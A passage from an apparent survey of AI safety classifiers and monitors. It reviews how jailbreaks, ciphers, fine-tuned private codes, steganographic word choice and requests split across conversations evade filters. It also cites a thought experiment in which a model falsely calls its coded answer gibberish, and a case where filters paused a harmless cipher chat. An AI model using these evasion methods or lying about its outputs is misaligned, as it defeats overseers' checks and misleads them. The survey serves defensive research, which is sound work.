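| Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) | The conversation, with a written policy | Fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1.19 million examples | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a harm category and, for responses, a refusal label |

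Most of WildGuard's training data is synthetic. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and used them to disguise both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat every strange prompt as an attack. They asked several models to write a refusal and a compliant response to each prompt, then used GPT-4 to check the labels. In a sample of 500, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 92% of prompt-harm labels and 95% of refusal labels, but only 82% of response-harm labels.

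On jailbreak prompts from WildGuard's own test set, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 32.6%, its successor Llama Guard 2 scored 46.1%, and WildGuard scored 85.5%. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only when both are perfect. The test set favours WildGuard because the same process produced both the test prompts and WildGuard's training prompts. WildGuard's score fell to 77.1% when it was trained without the synthetic jailbreaks.

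Rao and colleagues also tested whether one model should learn all three tasks. They compared the full WildGuard with three models that each learned a single task:

| Task and test set (F1, %) | One model per task | One model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public benchmarks | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuard's test set | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Response harm, public benchmarks | 76.4 | 82.4 |
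| Response harm, WildGuard's test set | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Refusal, XSTest responses | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Refusal, WildGuard's test set | 87.3 | 88.6 |

The paper reports that joint training scores higher on every test except XSTest, but the single-task model also scores slightly higher on prompts from WildGuard's test set. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, the exception being joint training's six-point gain for response harm on public benchmarks.

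That gain may come from the extra data that joint training makes usable. More than half of the training examples have no response, so a model that only learns response harm can't use them. Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. When Rao and colleagues removed about 9,500 prompts written by human annotators, all without responses, the score for response harm on public benchmarks also fell from 82.4% to 76.4%. Learning to judge prompts seems to help a classifier judge responses, and Anthropic's experience with its pair classifier also suggests this.

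The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a larger effort. Some of its synthetic prompts come in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier doesn't learn to associate "make" with danger. The harmful responses came from a pretrained model without safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, reaching an F1 above 90% against human labels on a validation set.

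The team added the "controversial" label because developers disagree about what a classifier should block. They split the training data in half and trained both strict and lenient models on each half. Each model then labelled the half it had not seen. The team labelled an example "controversial" when the strict and lenient models disagreed about it. An operator can treat these examples as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

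This flexibility also inflates the headline scores. Qwen3Guard's largest version averages 90.0% on seven English prompt benchmarks, but that average uses whichever mode scores better on each benchmark. The published scores average 86.2% for strict mode alone and 86.3% for loose mode alone, both slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older classifier. On responses, Qwen3Guard leads even in strict mode alone, averaging 83.6% compared with 79.9% for WildGuard, the best competitor.

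The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also finds that safety labels differ more between benchmarks for prompts than for responses. It suggests that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe because the model is expected to answer them safely, while others label them unsafe so that they can be blocked before the model answers. If so, judging responses is a better-defined task for a classifier than judging prompts.

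Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, it scores each token based on all the earlier ones, with one output head for safety and another for the category of harm. This is similar to Anthropic's value head, but with three safety labels instead of a single score.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) takes the operator's written policy at run time, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the classifier. *CourtGuard* (2026) also aims to allow rule changes without retraining, and it works with different underlying models. Its verdicts often conflicted with WildGuard's labels, partly because CourtGuard gives one verdict and WildGuard gives three. If a response refuses and then complies, WildGuard can record the refusal separately from the harm, but CourtGuard has to combine them in one verdict.

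Even with a policy that defines what to detect, a classifier may miss violations in a specialised domain if it wasn't trained on examples from that domain. *ExpGuard* (2026), a classifier for specialised domains, provides some evidence of this. Removing the specialist examples from its training data lowered its F1 on specialist prompts from 93.3% to 85.3%, while its scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly.

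### How far do classifiers fall on unfamiliar attacks?

For the automated test described earlier, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreak attempts with techniques and text transformations that they had kept out of the augmentation step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of them without the classifiers and over 95% with the improved classifiers. No single transformation got answers to all ten forbidden questions.

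The test was partly familiar, though. All the attempts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution. The team also set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in the wider jailbreak collection that included the held-out attempts, so the thresholds were not set independently of the test.

The held-out attempts were new to the prompt classifier but not necessarily to the response classifier, because an unfamiliar prompt can produce an ordinary harmful answer. The response classifier did better on these attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the new jailbreaks made the generating model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

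In the same experiments, the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers were more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet used as a classifier with only a prompt to guide it, even when Sonnet was asked to reason first or given 32 examples. Among fine-tuned prompt classifiers, larger ones lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

Open classifiers do much worse in independent tests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe prompts in three ways. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of the originals, but only 50% after a template-based attack, 20% after a code-based attack and 12% after a standard text encoding. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten kinds of attack to 1,879 unsafe prompts. Its own method blocked 94.05% of the disguised prompts, a rate 36% to 65% higher than those of three existing classifiers. That method was designed for disguised prompts, so the weakness of the other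 three is probably the more general finding.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. The new prompts mostly put the request in a professional setting, such as research or corporate security, instead of disguising the text.

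These accuracy figures combine two effects. The public prompts include about 500 harmless ones and the new prompts only ten, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. The published totals are enough to estimate what share of the *harmful* prompts each classifier caught, if one assumes that it handled the ten new harmless prompts about as well as other harmless ones:

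| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still show declines after this correction. Llama Guard 3's performance changes little, because it already caught few of the public attacks.

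The cause of the two large declines is less clear. Young suggests that the best classifiers may have been trained on the public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the new prompts could be a different and harder kind. Some of the labels are also debatable. One printed example of a new attack is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which looks reasonable. A classifier that allows it may be following a different policy rather than failing to generalise. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because there were only 145 new prompts, all written for this study.

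Young also found that smaller classifiers sometimes beat larger ones from the same family, which seems to contradict Anthropic's results. But the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 may have caught more attacks just by being stricter, since it flagged about 36% of harmless prompts, compared with about 3% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Sharma and colleagues compared sizes more fairly, at the same false-positive rate.

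Two of the classifiers sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2. Young attributes this to their earlier training as general assistants. Anthropic's template method avoids this failure because the system reads the probability of a fixed word and never lets the classifier write freely. Wang and colleagues tried prompt injections on several open classifiers, and the attacks did not make them write irrelevant text instead of classifying. The survey still concludes that these classifiers need to generalise better across types of attack.

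The tests by *AdaptiveGuard*, *DecipherGuard* and Young all measure how well classifiers recognise harmful *prompts*. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard can also read responses, which may be plainly harmful even when the request sounds professional. The results therefore show how much an operator risks by checking only the prompt, but not how much worse a pair classifier would perform under the same attacks.

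### When the grader is also the filter

A jailbreak test needs a grader to decide which responses are harmful, and a classifier is a convenient choice. But if the researcher also uses that classifier as the defence, the defence will always get a perfect score.

Suppose 100 jailbreak attempts produce 40 harmful responses, and a poor classifier detects only ten of them. A researcher who uses this classifier as the grader will measure an attack success rate of 10%. If the researcher also uses it as a filter, it will block those ten responses, and the grader will find nothing harmful in the rest because it is the same classifier. The measured success rate falls from 10% to zero, while the true rate falls from 40% to 30%.

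If the same classifier is used as both filter and grader, with the same text and threshold, the measured attack success rate is always zero, because a successful attack would have to score below the threshold to pass the filter and above it to count as harmful. If the filter and grader are different models with similar training, they will probably miss some of the same harmful responses, and the measured success rate will still be too low.

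Rao and colleagues avoid the exact form of this problem. They used WildGuard to filter exchanges with a model that had little resistance to jailbreaks, and had GPT-4 judge whether the final responses complied with 2,000 harmful prompts. The attack success rate fell from 79.8% without a filter to 2.4% with WildGuard and 53.1% with Llama Guard 2. But GPT-4 had also checked the labels in WildGuard's training data, so WildGuard was partly trained to match GPT-4's judgments. The method used to produce the test prompts had also produced many of WildGuard's training prompts. WildGuard's advantage over Llama Guard 2 is too large to dismiss, but it might have been smaller with a different grader and different attacks.

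The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train a small chatbot, rewarding responses that the classifier labeled safe. A chatbot trained this way can learn to get better scores from the classifier without becoming safer, so the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* evaluates it with two other graders. For one version of the trained chatbot, WildGuard rated 98.1% of responses safe, but a much larger Qwen model rated only 86.5% safe.

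## Can the classifier catch harmful answers written in code or disguise?

In an encoded response, the generating model hides the content with a cipher, a standard text encoding or agreed substitutions. To do this, the model needs a key, the rule that connects the code to ordinary language. It can get the key only from its training or from the text in its context. Whether a classifier can read the response depends largely on whether it has the same key.

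### Where the key is

The rules for decoding a standard encoding are public. Base64, for example, rewrites computer data as plain letters and digits so that it can pass through systems built for text, and large language models learn it from their training data. A response classifier whose underlying model has learned Base64 can read a Base64 answer without seeing the prompt. An operator could also run an ordinary decoding program on the response before the classifier reads it.

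When the disguise uses agreed substitutions, as in the volcano example, the prompt contains the key, so only a pair classifier receives both the key and the answer. In Anthropic's example, "food flavorings" stands for chemical reagents. Some of the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues describe are harder to detect because the prompt gives clues to the substitution in a riddle instead of stating it. A pair classifier receives all the clues but still has to solve the riddle.

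Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a customer can use those examples to teach the generating model a private code. The key is then stored in the model's weights and appears in neither the prompt nor the response, so a classifier that reads only text would have to break the code without the key.

A user might also agree on a code with the generating model elsewhere, such as in an earlier conversation. The model can only use that code if the system puts that conversation, or a saved note of it, back into its context. If the operator gives the classifier the same text, the classifier also has the key to the code.

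| Type of code | Prompt classifier | Response classifier | Pair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | Can read an encoded request, but doesn't see the answer | Can read the answer if it knows the encoding | Can read both if it knows the encoding |
| Agreed substitutions | Can notice the prompt setting up a code | Can at most notice odd wording | Can read the answer |
| Learned code | Can at most notice a code in the request | Can at most notice a code in the answer | Can at most notice a code in either |

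The table distinguishes reading a code from noticing one. A page of scrambled letters is obviously in code, even to someone who can't decipher it. A cake recipe in which the ingredients stand for something else is easy to decipher with the key, but without the key there may be no sign that it is in code.

### Does a classifier have to read as well as the generating model?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. An attacker can exploit any ability the generating model has, including reading and writing in code, and a filter built on a weaker model may be unable to read that code. New abilities also appear unpredictably as models grow, so a developer can't list every code in advance. The paper concludes that complete protection will probably require safeguards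 based on similarly sophisticated models.

Their experiments show how a more capable model can be easier to attack. They sent 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for answers in the same encoding. GPT-4 understood the requests and gave forbidden help 34% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave such help only 3% of the time.

This result is about a generating model's own refusals, though, and it also shows that a safety check can fail even when it reads code as well as the generator does. GPT-4 was both the check and the generator, and it still complied with a third of the Base64 requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model can understand an unusual input without applying its safety rules to it. A classifier could fail in the same way, so it needs to be able to read the code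 and be trained to apply its rules to encoded text.

A classifier may also work if it is somewhat less capable than the model it guards, partly because reading a code is usually easier than writing it. In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 58% of the time, but encoded them perfectly only 42% of the time. A classifier also doesn't need a perfect reading. If it misreads a tenth of the words in a set of weapons instructions, it can still recognise the subject, whereas the same error rate in the answer could make the instructions useless to the attacker.

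A classifier can block a coded exchange without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained a prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. To use an agreed substitution, the attacker has to explain it to the generating model, and the explanation may be easier to recognise than the coded answer. Anthropic's Haiku-based pair classifier also did well in red teaming while guarding the much more capable Claude Opus 4, so a classifier evidently doesn't need to be as capable as the generating model to protect it usefully.

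This reply is weakest when the harmful answer doesn't look encoded. Wei and colleagues expect more capable models to get better at steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. A weaker classifier might then be unable to read the message or even notice it.

### Harmless uses of codes

Blocking every code would hinder many legitimate users. Programmers handle Base64 in login tokens and email attachments, and they often define short names for things and ask a model to use them. Puzzle solvers ask chatbots for help with ciphers.

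Research on rare languages can look even more like an attack. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can learn a language from materials in its prompt, an ability that could help speakers of languages with little written text. The researchers created "new" languages by scrambling the alphabets of ten existing ones, then gave GPT-5.1 word lists, example translations and grammar notes, and asked it to translate in both directions. A classifier that blocked every prompt introducing a private vocabulary would block this experiment.

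For *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a short greeting in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The message asked whether the model could understand it and, if so, to call the writer by a certain name. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters flagged the message and paused the chat. This is a single anecdote, and what triggered the filter is unknown, but the cipher is the only suspicious thing about the message.

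A classifier can have a low flag rate and still block harmless coded conversations. If one conversation in 5,000 uses a cipher for a harmless purpose, a classifier that blocked all of these would add only 0.02 percentage points to the flag rate, but it would make the chatbot useless for anyone who wanted help with a cipher. To measure how often it wrongly blocks them, an operator would need to test the classifier on a separate set of harmless coded conversations.

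A classifier that can read the code avoids most of these mistaken refusals, because it can see that the deciphered greeting is harmless. If a small classifier notices a code it can't read, the operator can pass the exchange to a more capable classifier instead of refusing it. That works for standard encodings and difficult riddles, but is much less useful for a learned code, because the more capable classifier doesn't have the key either.

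### What encoding costs the attacker

Writing in code also makes the generating model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using the two attacks mentioned earlier that combined a scattered request with a disguised answer. The model's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

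Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 normally beats that by 49.2 percentage points, but only by 7.3 points under the more damaging attack and 24 points under the other. The attacks therefore removed about 85% and 51% of the model's advantage over guessing.

These figures may not apply to agreed substitutions, since neither disguise depended on the prompt. The loss could be much smaller if the generating model only has to rename a few things and can write the rest in ordinary English. The test also can't separate the loss caused by reassembling the request from the loss caused by disguising the answer.

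Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, studied this kind of loss more generally. Because it is hard to grade weapons instructions, they made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The accuracy when jailbroken counts only the questions that the model answered, so frequent refusals alone don't raise an attack's tax. The two attacks on Opus 4 would have taxes of about 56% and 34% if the model answered every question. Across the eight kinds of attack that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it had no clear relationship with how often the attack succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this kind of variation that attackers can probably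 find new disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

Whether newer models lose less depends on how familiar the code is. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent requests in a common shift cipher. The outcome was unclear for 62% of GPT-4's responses and 91% of Claude v1.3's, often because the model didn't understand. They predicted that GPT-5 might follow such requests. Sweigart found that by April 2026 even the fast models, which answer without long reasoning, could read this cipher.

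Less familiar codes remained difficult for language models in 2025. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) sorts ciphers by difficulty, from easy ones such as simple letter shifts to hard ones such as modern encryption. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the easy ciphers, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but all three struggled with medium and hard ones. They also struggled with one cipher in the easy group that is rare in training data and makes a text about eight times as long in tokens.

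The best recent evidence on entirely new codes comes from the scrambled languages. GPT-5.1 couldn't undo the scrambling even with step-by-step instructions. When it had the word lists, examples and grammar notes, only 11.9% of its translations into English scored better than the worst possible grade, compared with 1% of its translations from English into the scrambled languages. This again suggests that reading a code is easier than writing it. An attacker could make the task easier by giving the model the key to the alphabet, which Bafna and colleagues did not do in their main tests.

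Models also seem to struggle to reason in code, even in well-known ciphers. Bafna and colleagues cite *All code, no thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) as evidence of this, and in their own experiments GPT-5.1 did best on reasoning questions when it first translated them into English and solved them there. A generating model could probably reduce the loss in accuracy by reasoning in plain language and encoding only its final answer, but a classifier could then read the reasoning if the operator gave it access.

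Larger models don't always lose less. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found similar losses for most attacks, but those attacks mostly rephrased or translated requests instead of enciphering them. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to use a scrambled alphabet and tested them on school science questions. The gap between their scores in plain text and in cipher shrank as the models got larger. The loss therefore seems to be shrinking for common codes and for codes that a model has been trained to use, but the tests of GPT-5.1 suggest that it was still large for new codes introduced in a prompt.

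Attackers therefore face a trade-off between hiding an answer from the classifier and getting a good answer. If the classifier and the generating model come from the same developer, the codes that the classifier can't read tend to be ones that the model writes poorly. An attacker can get around this by fine-tuning the model to use an obscure code well.

### Codes taught through fine-tuning

Companies that offer fine-tuning normally run a classifier over the customer's examples and reject the dataset if too many look harmful. Harmful examples written in a private code can pass this check. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether these companies could instead detect the harmful requests later, when the customer uses the fine-tuned model.

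The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers and on several harmless tasks, such as answering questions about proteins. Some of the ciphers scramble the alphabet or replace letters with numbers, and two others hide a message inside innocent-looking verse. They dropped two stronger ciphers because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them even after fine-tuning.

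They compared four monitors: OpenAI's moderation classifier, a Claude Sonnet model prompted to judge the prompt and response, the fine-tuned model prompted to judge its own exchange, and a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token. They trained the probe on four of the ciphers and kept three for testing. The test requests were all new, including those in ciphers used for training. The table gives the share of harmful enciphered requests that each monitor caught.

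| Cipher | Used to train the probe? | Moderation classifier | Prompted Claude | Fine-tuned model itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number code | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Scrambled alphabet, first version | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Scrambled alphabet, second version | Yes | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hidden in verse, first version | Yes | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
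| Scrambled alphabet, third version | No | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Hidden in verse, second version | No | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Letter-grid cipher | No | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The moderation classifier failed almost completely, as Wei and colleagues predicted a filter would if it couldn't read the code. Prompted Claude's results support the counterargument that a filter can catch harmful requests just by noticing that they are in code. It caught every harmful request in the scrambled alphabets without having the keys, probably because its instructions told it to look for enciphered content and treat doubtful cases as unsafe. It missed about 54% and 19% of the harmful requests in the two ciphers hidden in verse, which don't look like ciphers.

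The probe did best overall, averaging 99.4% across the seven ciphers. It transferred well to the three it had not seen in training, although only one of these, the letter-grid cipher, was from a new family. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on the models fine-tuned for harmless tasks, so it wasn't flagging everything.

The probe may have learned to recognise ciphers rather than harm. Youstra and colleagues tested the cipher-trained models only on harmful requests, so the results don't establish that the probe could tell an enciphered greeting from an enciphered request for weapons instructions. They favour the explanation that it learned to recognise harm. They found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unseen ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it greatly. But a probe that was learning to recognise ciphers would show the same improvement.

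*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) has better evidence that probes can detect harm in encoded text. The researchers tested existing probes on text in five ciphers, measuring how often a harmful example scored higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was about 60% when the underlying model couldn't read the ciphers, and 98.85% after the researchers fine-tuned the model to read them. This improvement probably came from the model's new understanding of the text, since the probes had no further training in which they could have learned that ciphers are suspicious.

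A probe may therefore satisfy the parity principle without being a capable model itself, because it uses the generating model's own interpretation of the code. An attack works only if the generating model can interpret the request, and the probe can try to detect that interpretation.

This seems to conflict with the poor performance of Youstra and colleagues' plain-text probe. The results may differ because Youstra and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. If fine-tuning moves all of a probe's scores up or down together, a fixed threshold stops working, but harmful examples can still score higher than harmless ones. A provider would then need to set a new threshold for each fine-tuned model.

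Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data might be able to change the model's activations as well as its answers. The attacker could also train the fine-tuned model to approve its own exchanges when it judges them.

They also did not train or test the probe on a subtler attack that Davies, Winsor and colleagues described in 2025, in which the fine-tuned model conveys its answer by choosing between equally innocent wordings. Each response can be an ordinary refusal, and only someone who knows what the choice of wording means can tell that it contains an answer. A text classifier then has no harmful content or visible code to detect.

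## Are there requests that no cheaper filter can recognise?

If a model can hide an answer in its choice between innocent wordings, training a better text classifier may not help. Several groups have tried to prove that no classifier can recognise certain exchanges. Their theorems cover every program, whether they call it a filter, a guard or a censorship mechanism, that reads text and decides whether to let it through.

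### Judging what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form from rules about meaning. A simple program can perfectly enforce a rule about form, such as a ban on a list of words. A ban on malware is a rule about meaning, because whether code breaks it depends on what the code does when run.

No algorithm can enforce a ban on malware perfectly if programs can have any length and run for any amount of time. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and then deletes the user's files. That program does harm only if the computation finishes, so a perfect malware filter could determine whether every computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour.

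They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to chatbots, whose prompts, responses and memory are all finite. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can output every finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table with a verdict for each output. But if the rule is undecidable, no algorithm can build the correct table for every maximum length.

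The theorem also doesn't imply that filters make frequent mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any mix of outputs that users receive, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing else. This filter passes the outputs on a long list of permitted ones and blocks the rest. Nobody could check such a list by hand, but the filter's existence means that undecidability alone can't explain the error rates of real classifiers.

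### Answers in code and answers in pieces

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does apply to finite text. It assumes that the model can write in any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

In the volcano example, a response classifier can't determine whether "sugar" and "flour" have their usual meanings. The same problem arises with every other response, because for any permitted text and any forbidden text, some code turns one into the other. A filter that has to account for every code the user might know must therefore block every response or none.

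This treats a code that the user might know as one the user does know, and by that standard even a weather report would count as weapons instructions. An attacker would need to already have a particular weapons manual to invent a code that turns it into a particular weather report. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would usually have to choose a code without knowing the answer in advance. They also note that models make mistakes following such instructions, although giving the model a tool for running programs could fix this.

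The proof also covers only filters that read the response alone. Glukhov and colleagues say it wouldn't apply to "global" methods that use both the prompt and the response, so the result is partly an argument for a pair classifier.

Their last argument, that a forbidden request can be split into permitted ones, is harder to answer. Suppose the rule forbids explaining how to build a baking-soda volcano. Someone could ask in one conversation how to make a papier-mâché cone, in another why baking soda and an acid make pancakes rise, and in a third how to colour vinegar red. Each answer is permitted, but together they explain how to build the volcano. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't catch this, however capable it is, because no single exchange breaks the rule. The generating model can't catch it either if each conversation starts with an empty context.

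The user does need to know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. Every forbidden text is made of letters, for example, but a list of letters doesn't help someone who doesn't know what order to put them in. So this kind of attack is more useful to someone with some expertise than to the untrained person Anthropic had in mind when it concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

### Monitoring a whole conversation or account

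Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Researchers have since tested how much better a monitor works when it reads more than one exchange.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into about six subtasks each. Three open guard models, shown each subtask without the others, labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. The paper uses this result to check that the subtasks are harmless on their own, so it is better evidence that a single exchange reveals little about the overall task than that the classifiers are poor.

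A monitor can do much better when all the pieces arrive in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to complete tasks. Part of the benchmark comes from 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests. The monitors that judged the agent's actions gave a harmful transcript a higher score than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

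The monitors were much worse at raising the alarm at the right time, which Pramod and colleagues defined as after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the overall goal. All of them did poorly. The tests also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, whereas Anthropic's latest classifiers flag about 0.05% of all traffic. A monitor for a popular chatbot would need a much higher threshold for raising an alarm, so it would probably miss more attacks.

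When the pieces are in separate conversations, the monitor has to keep a record for each user. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) first measured how much attackers gain from separate conversations. They gave nine models the pieces of two tasks, making a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half the items on a rubric. The success rate was 18.7% when all the pieces were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

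The proposed monitor uses an expert-written list of capabilities, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. When a conversation produces one of these, the monitor adds it to an inventory for the user's account. It flags the account once the inventory contains enough components of a known attack. Harmless conversations add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker can't use them to dilute the evidence.

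But because the inventory never shrinks, the monitor might eventually flag an honest web developer who has built login pages and email tools for different clients. The list also covers only attacks that the experts thought of. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the monitor and uses a single account, leaving attackers with several accounts to future work.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

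Operators usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that such a filter cannot recognise harmful prompts in every case. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they can construct a generating model and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

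The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that anyone can open, but only by doing a long series of computing steps in order, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. Whoever makes the puzzle has a shortcut for making it quickly. The attacker locks a forbidden request in a puzzle that takes longer to open than the filter is allowed to run.

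A locked puzzle looks like random data, and ordinary writing is full of more or less random choices, such as which of two synonyms to use. The attacker can therefore hide the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, opens it and answers the request inside. A fast filter that recognised such prompts would have to extract information about the puzzle's contents without opening it, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

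Refusing everything unreadable doesn't help here, because the prompt is readable. The filter could reword each prompt to destroy the hidden message, but Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies machine-written text) can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can too. They add that nobody yet knows how to make a fully provable watermark of this sort.

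Two further theorems apply whether the filter is faster or slower than the model, as long as it can't break encryption. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by holding the private key to a code that anyone can write in. Customers can create a similar situation in practice by teaching a model private codes through fine-tuning, though the codes tested so far are much weaker than modern encryption.

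The theorem about responses applies to a powerful pair classifier, a filter that sees both the prompt and the response and can have more computing time than the model. For any harmless model, Ball and colleagues construct another model whose harmful responses no efficient filter can distinguish from the harmless model's responses. The new model hides a puzzle in its choice of words, and the puzzle is too hard for any efficient filter to solve. An "oracle", which represents the outside world, solves the puzzle and determines how harmful the response is. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle.

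Their example of this kind of harm is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem fits such cases, where nobody can easily foresee the effects of acting on the text. It is less relevant to jailbreaks, because someone who asks for weapons instructions has to be able to read them. No efficient program can solve the puzzle in the theorem, so the user couldn't solve it either without extra secret information.

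Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internals can't achieve safety, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They also ask why anyone would still use the untrusted model if the filter were as powerful, and how the developer would make such a filter itself safe.

This last step is less convincing for a chatbot whose developer trained both models. The classifier is easier to make safe than the chatbot because it only has to output a score and doesn't need to be helpful to the user. The theorems also don't show that the generating model's own judgment would work any better. In the proof about prompts, the model solves the puzzle and then follows the instructions inside, much as GPT-4 did with some of the harmful requests in Base64.

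### Asking the model what its own code means

If a filter can't read a coded answer, the operator could ask the model that wrote it what it means. This could fail, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues describe in an appendix to *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), a study of whether a model can be prevented from helping people make bombs. Their definition of success relies on human judges, who may use the generating model for help, for example when they can't read the language of a response.

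In the thought experiment, a coded prompt leads the model to give forbidden help in the same code, and to describe both the prompt and the answer as gibberish whenever anyone asks. A judge who doesn't know the code can ask the model what the answer means, but will get this false description even with full access to a model that can read the code. Wang and colleagues could not find a prompt that did all of this, but they think the problem could become serious when models are much more powerful.

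A model that checks itself can fail in the same way. If it checks within the same conversation, the instruction to deny everything is still in its context. A second call in a fresh context can leave out the prompt, but in the thought experiment the coded answer also contains the instruction. To judge the answer, the model would have to decode it without the prompt, and it would then read the instruction too. The fine-tuned Llama models did recognise most harmful requests in their own ciphers, but nobody had trained them to deny what the ciphers meant.

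A separate classifier that can read the code will also read the instruction, so using different weights doesn't completely solve the problem. But the thought experiment depends on extra text that makes one particular model obey, and that text may not work on a separate classifier, especially one trained to label instructions instead of following them.

### How far the theorems apply to real chatbots

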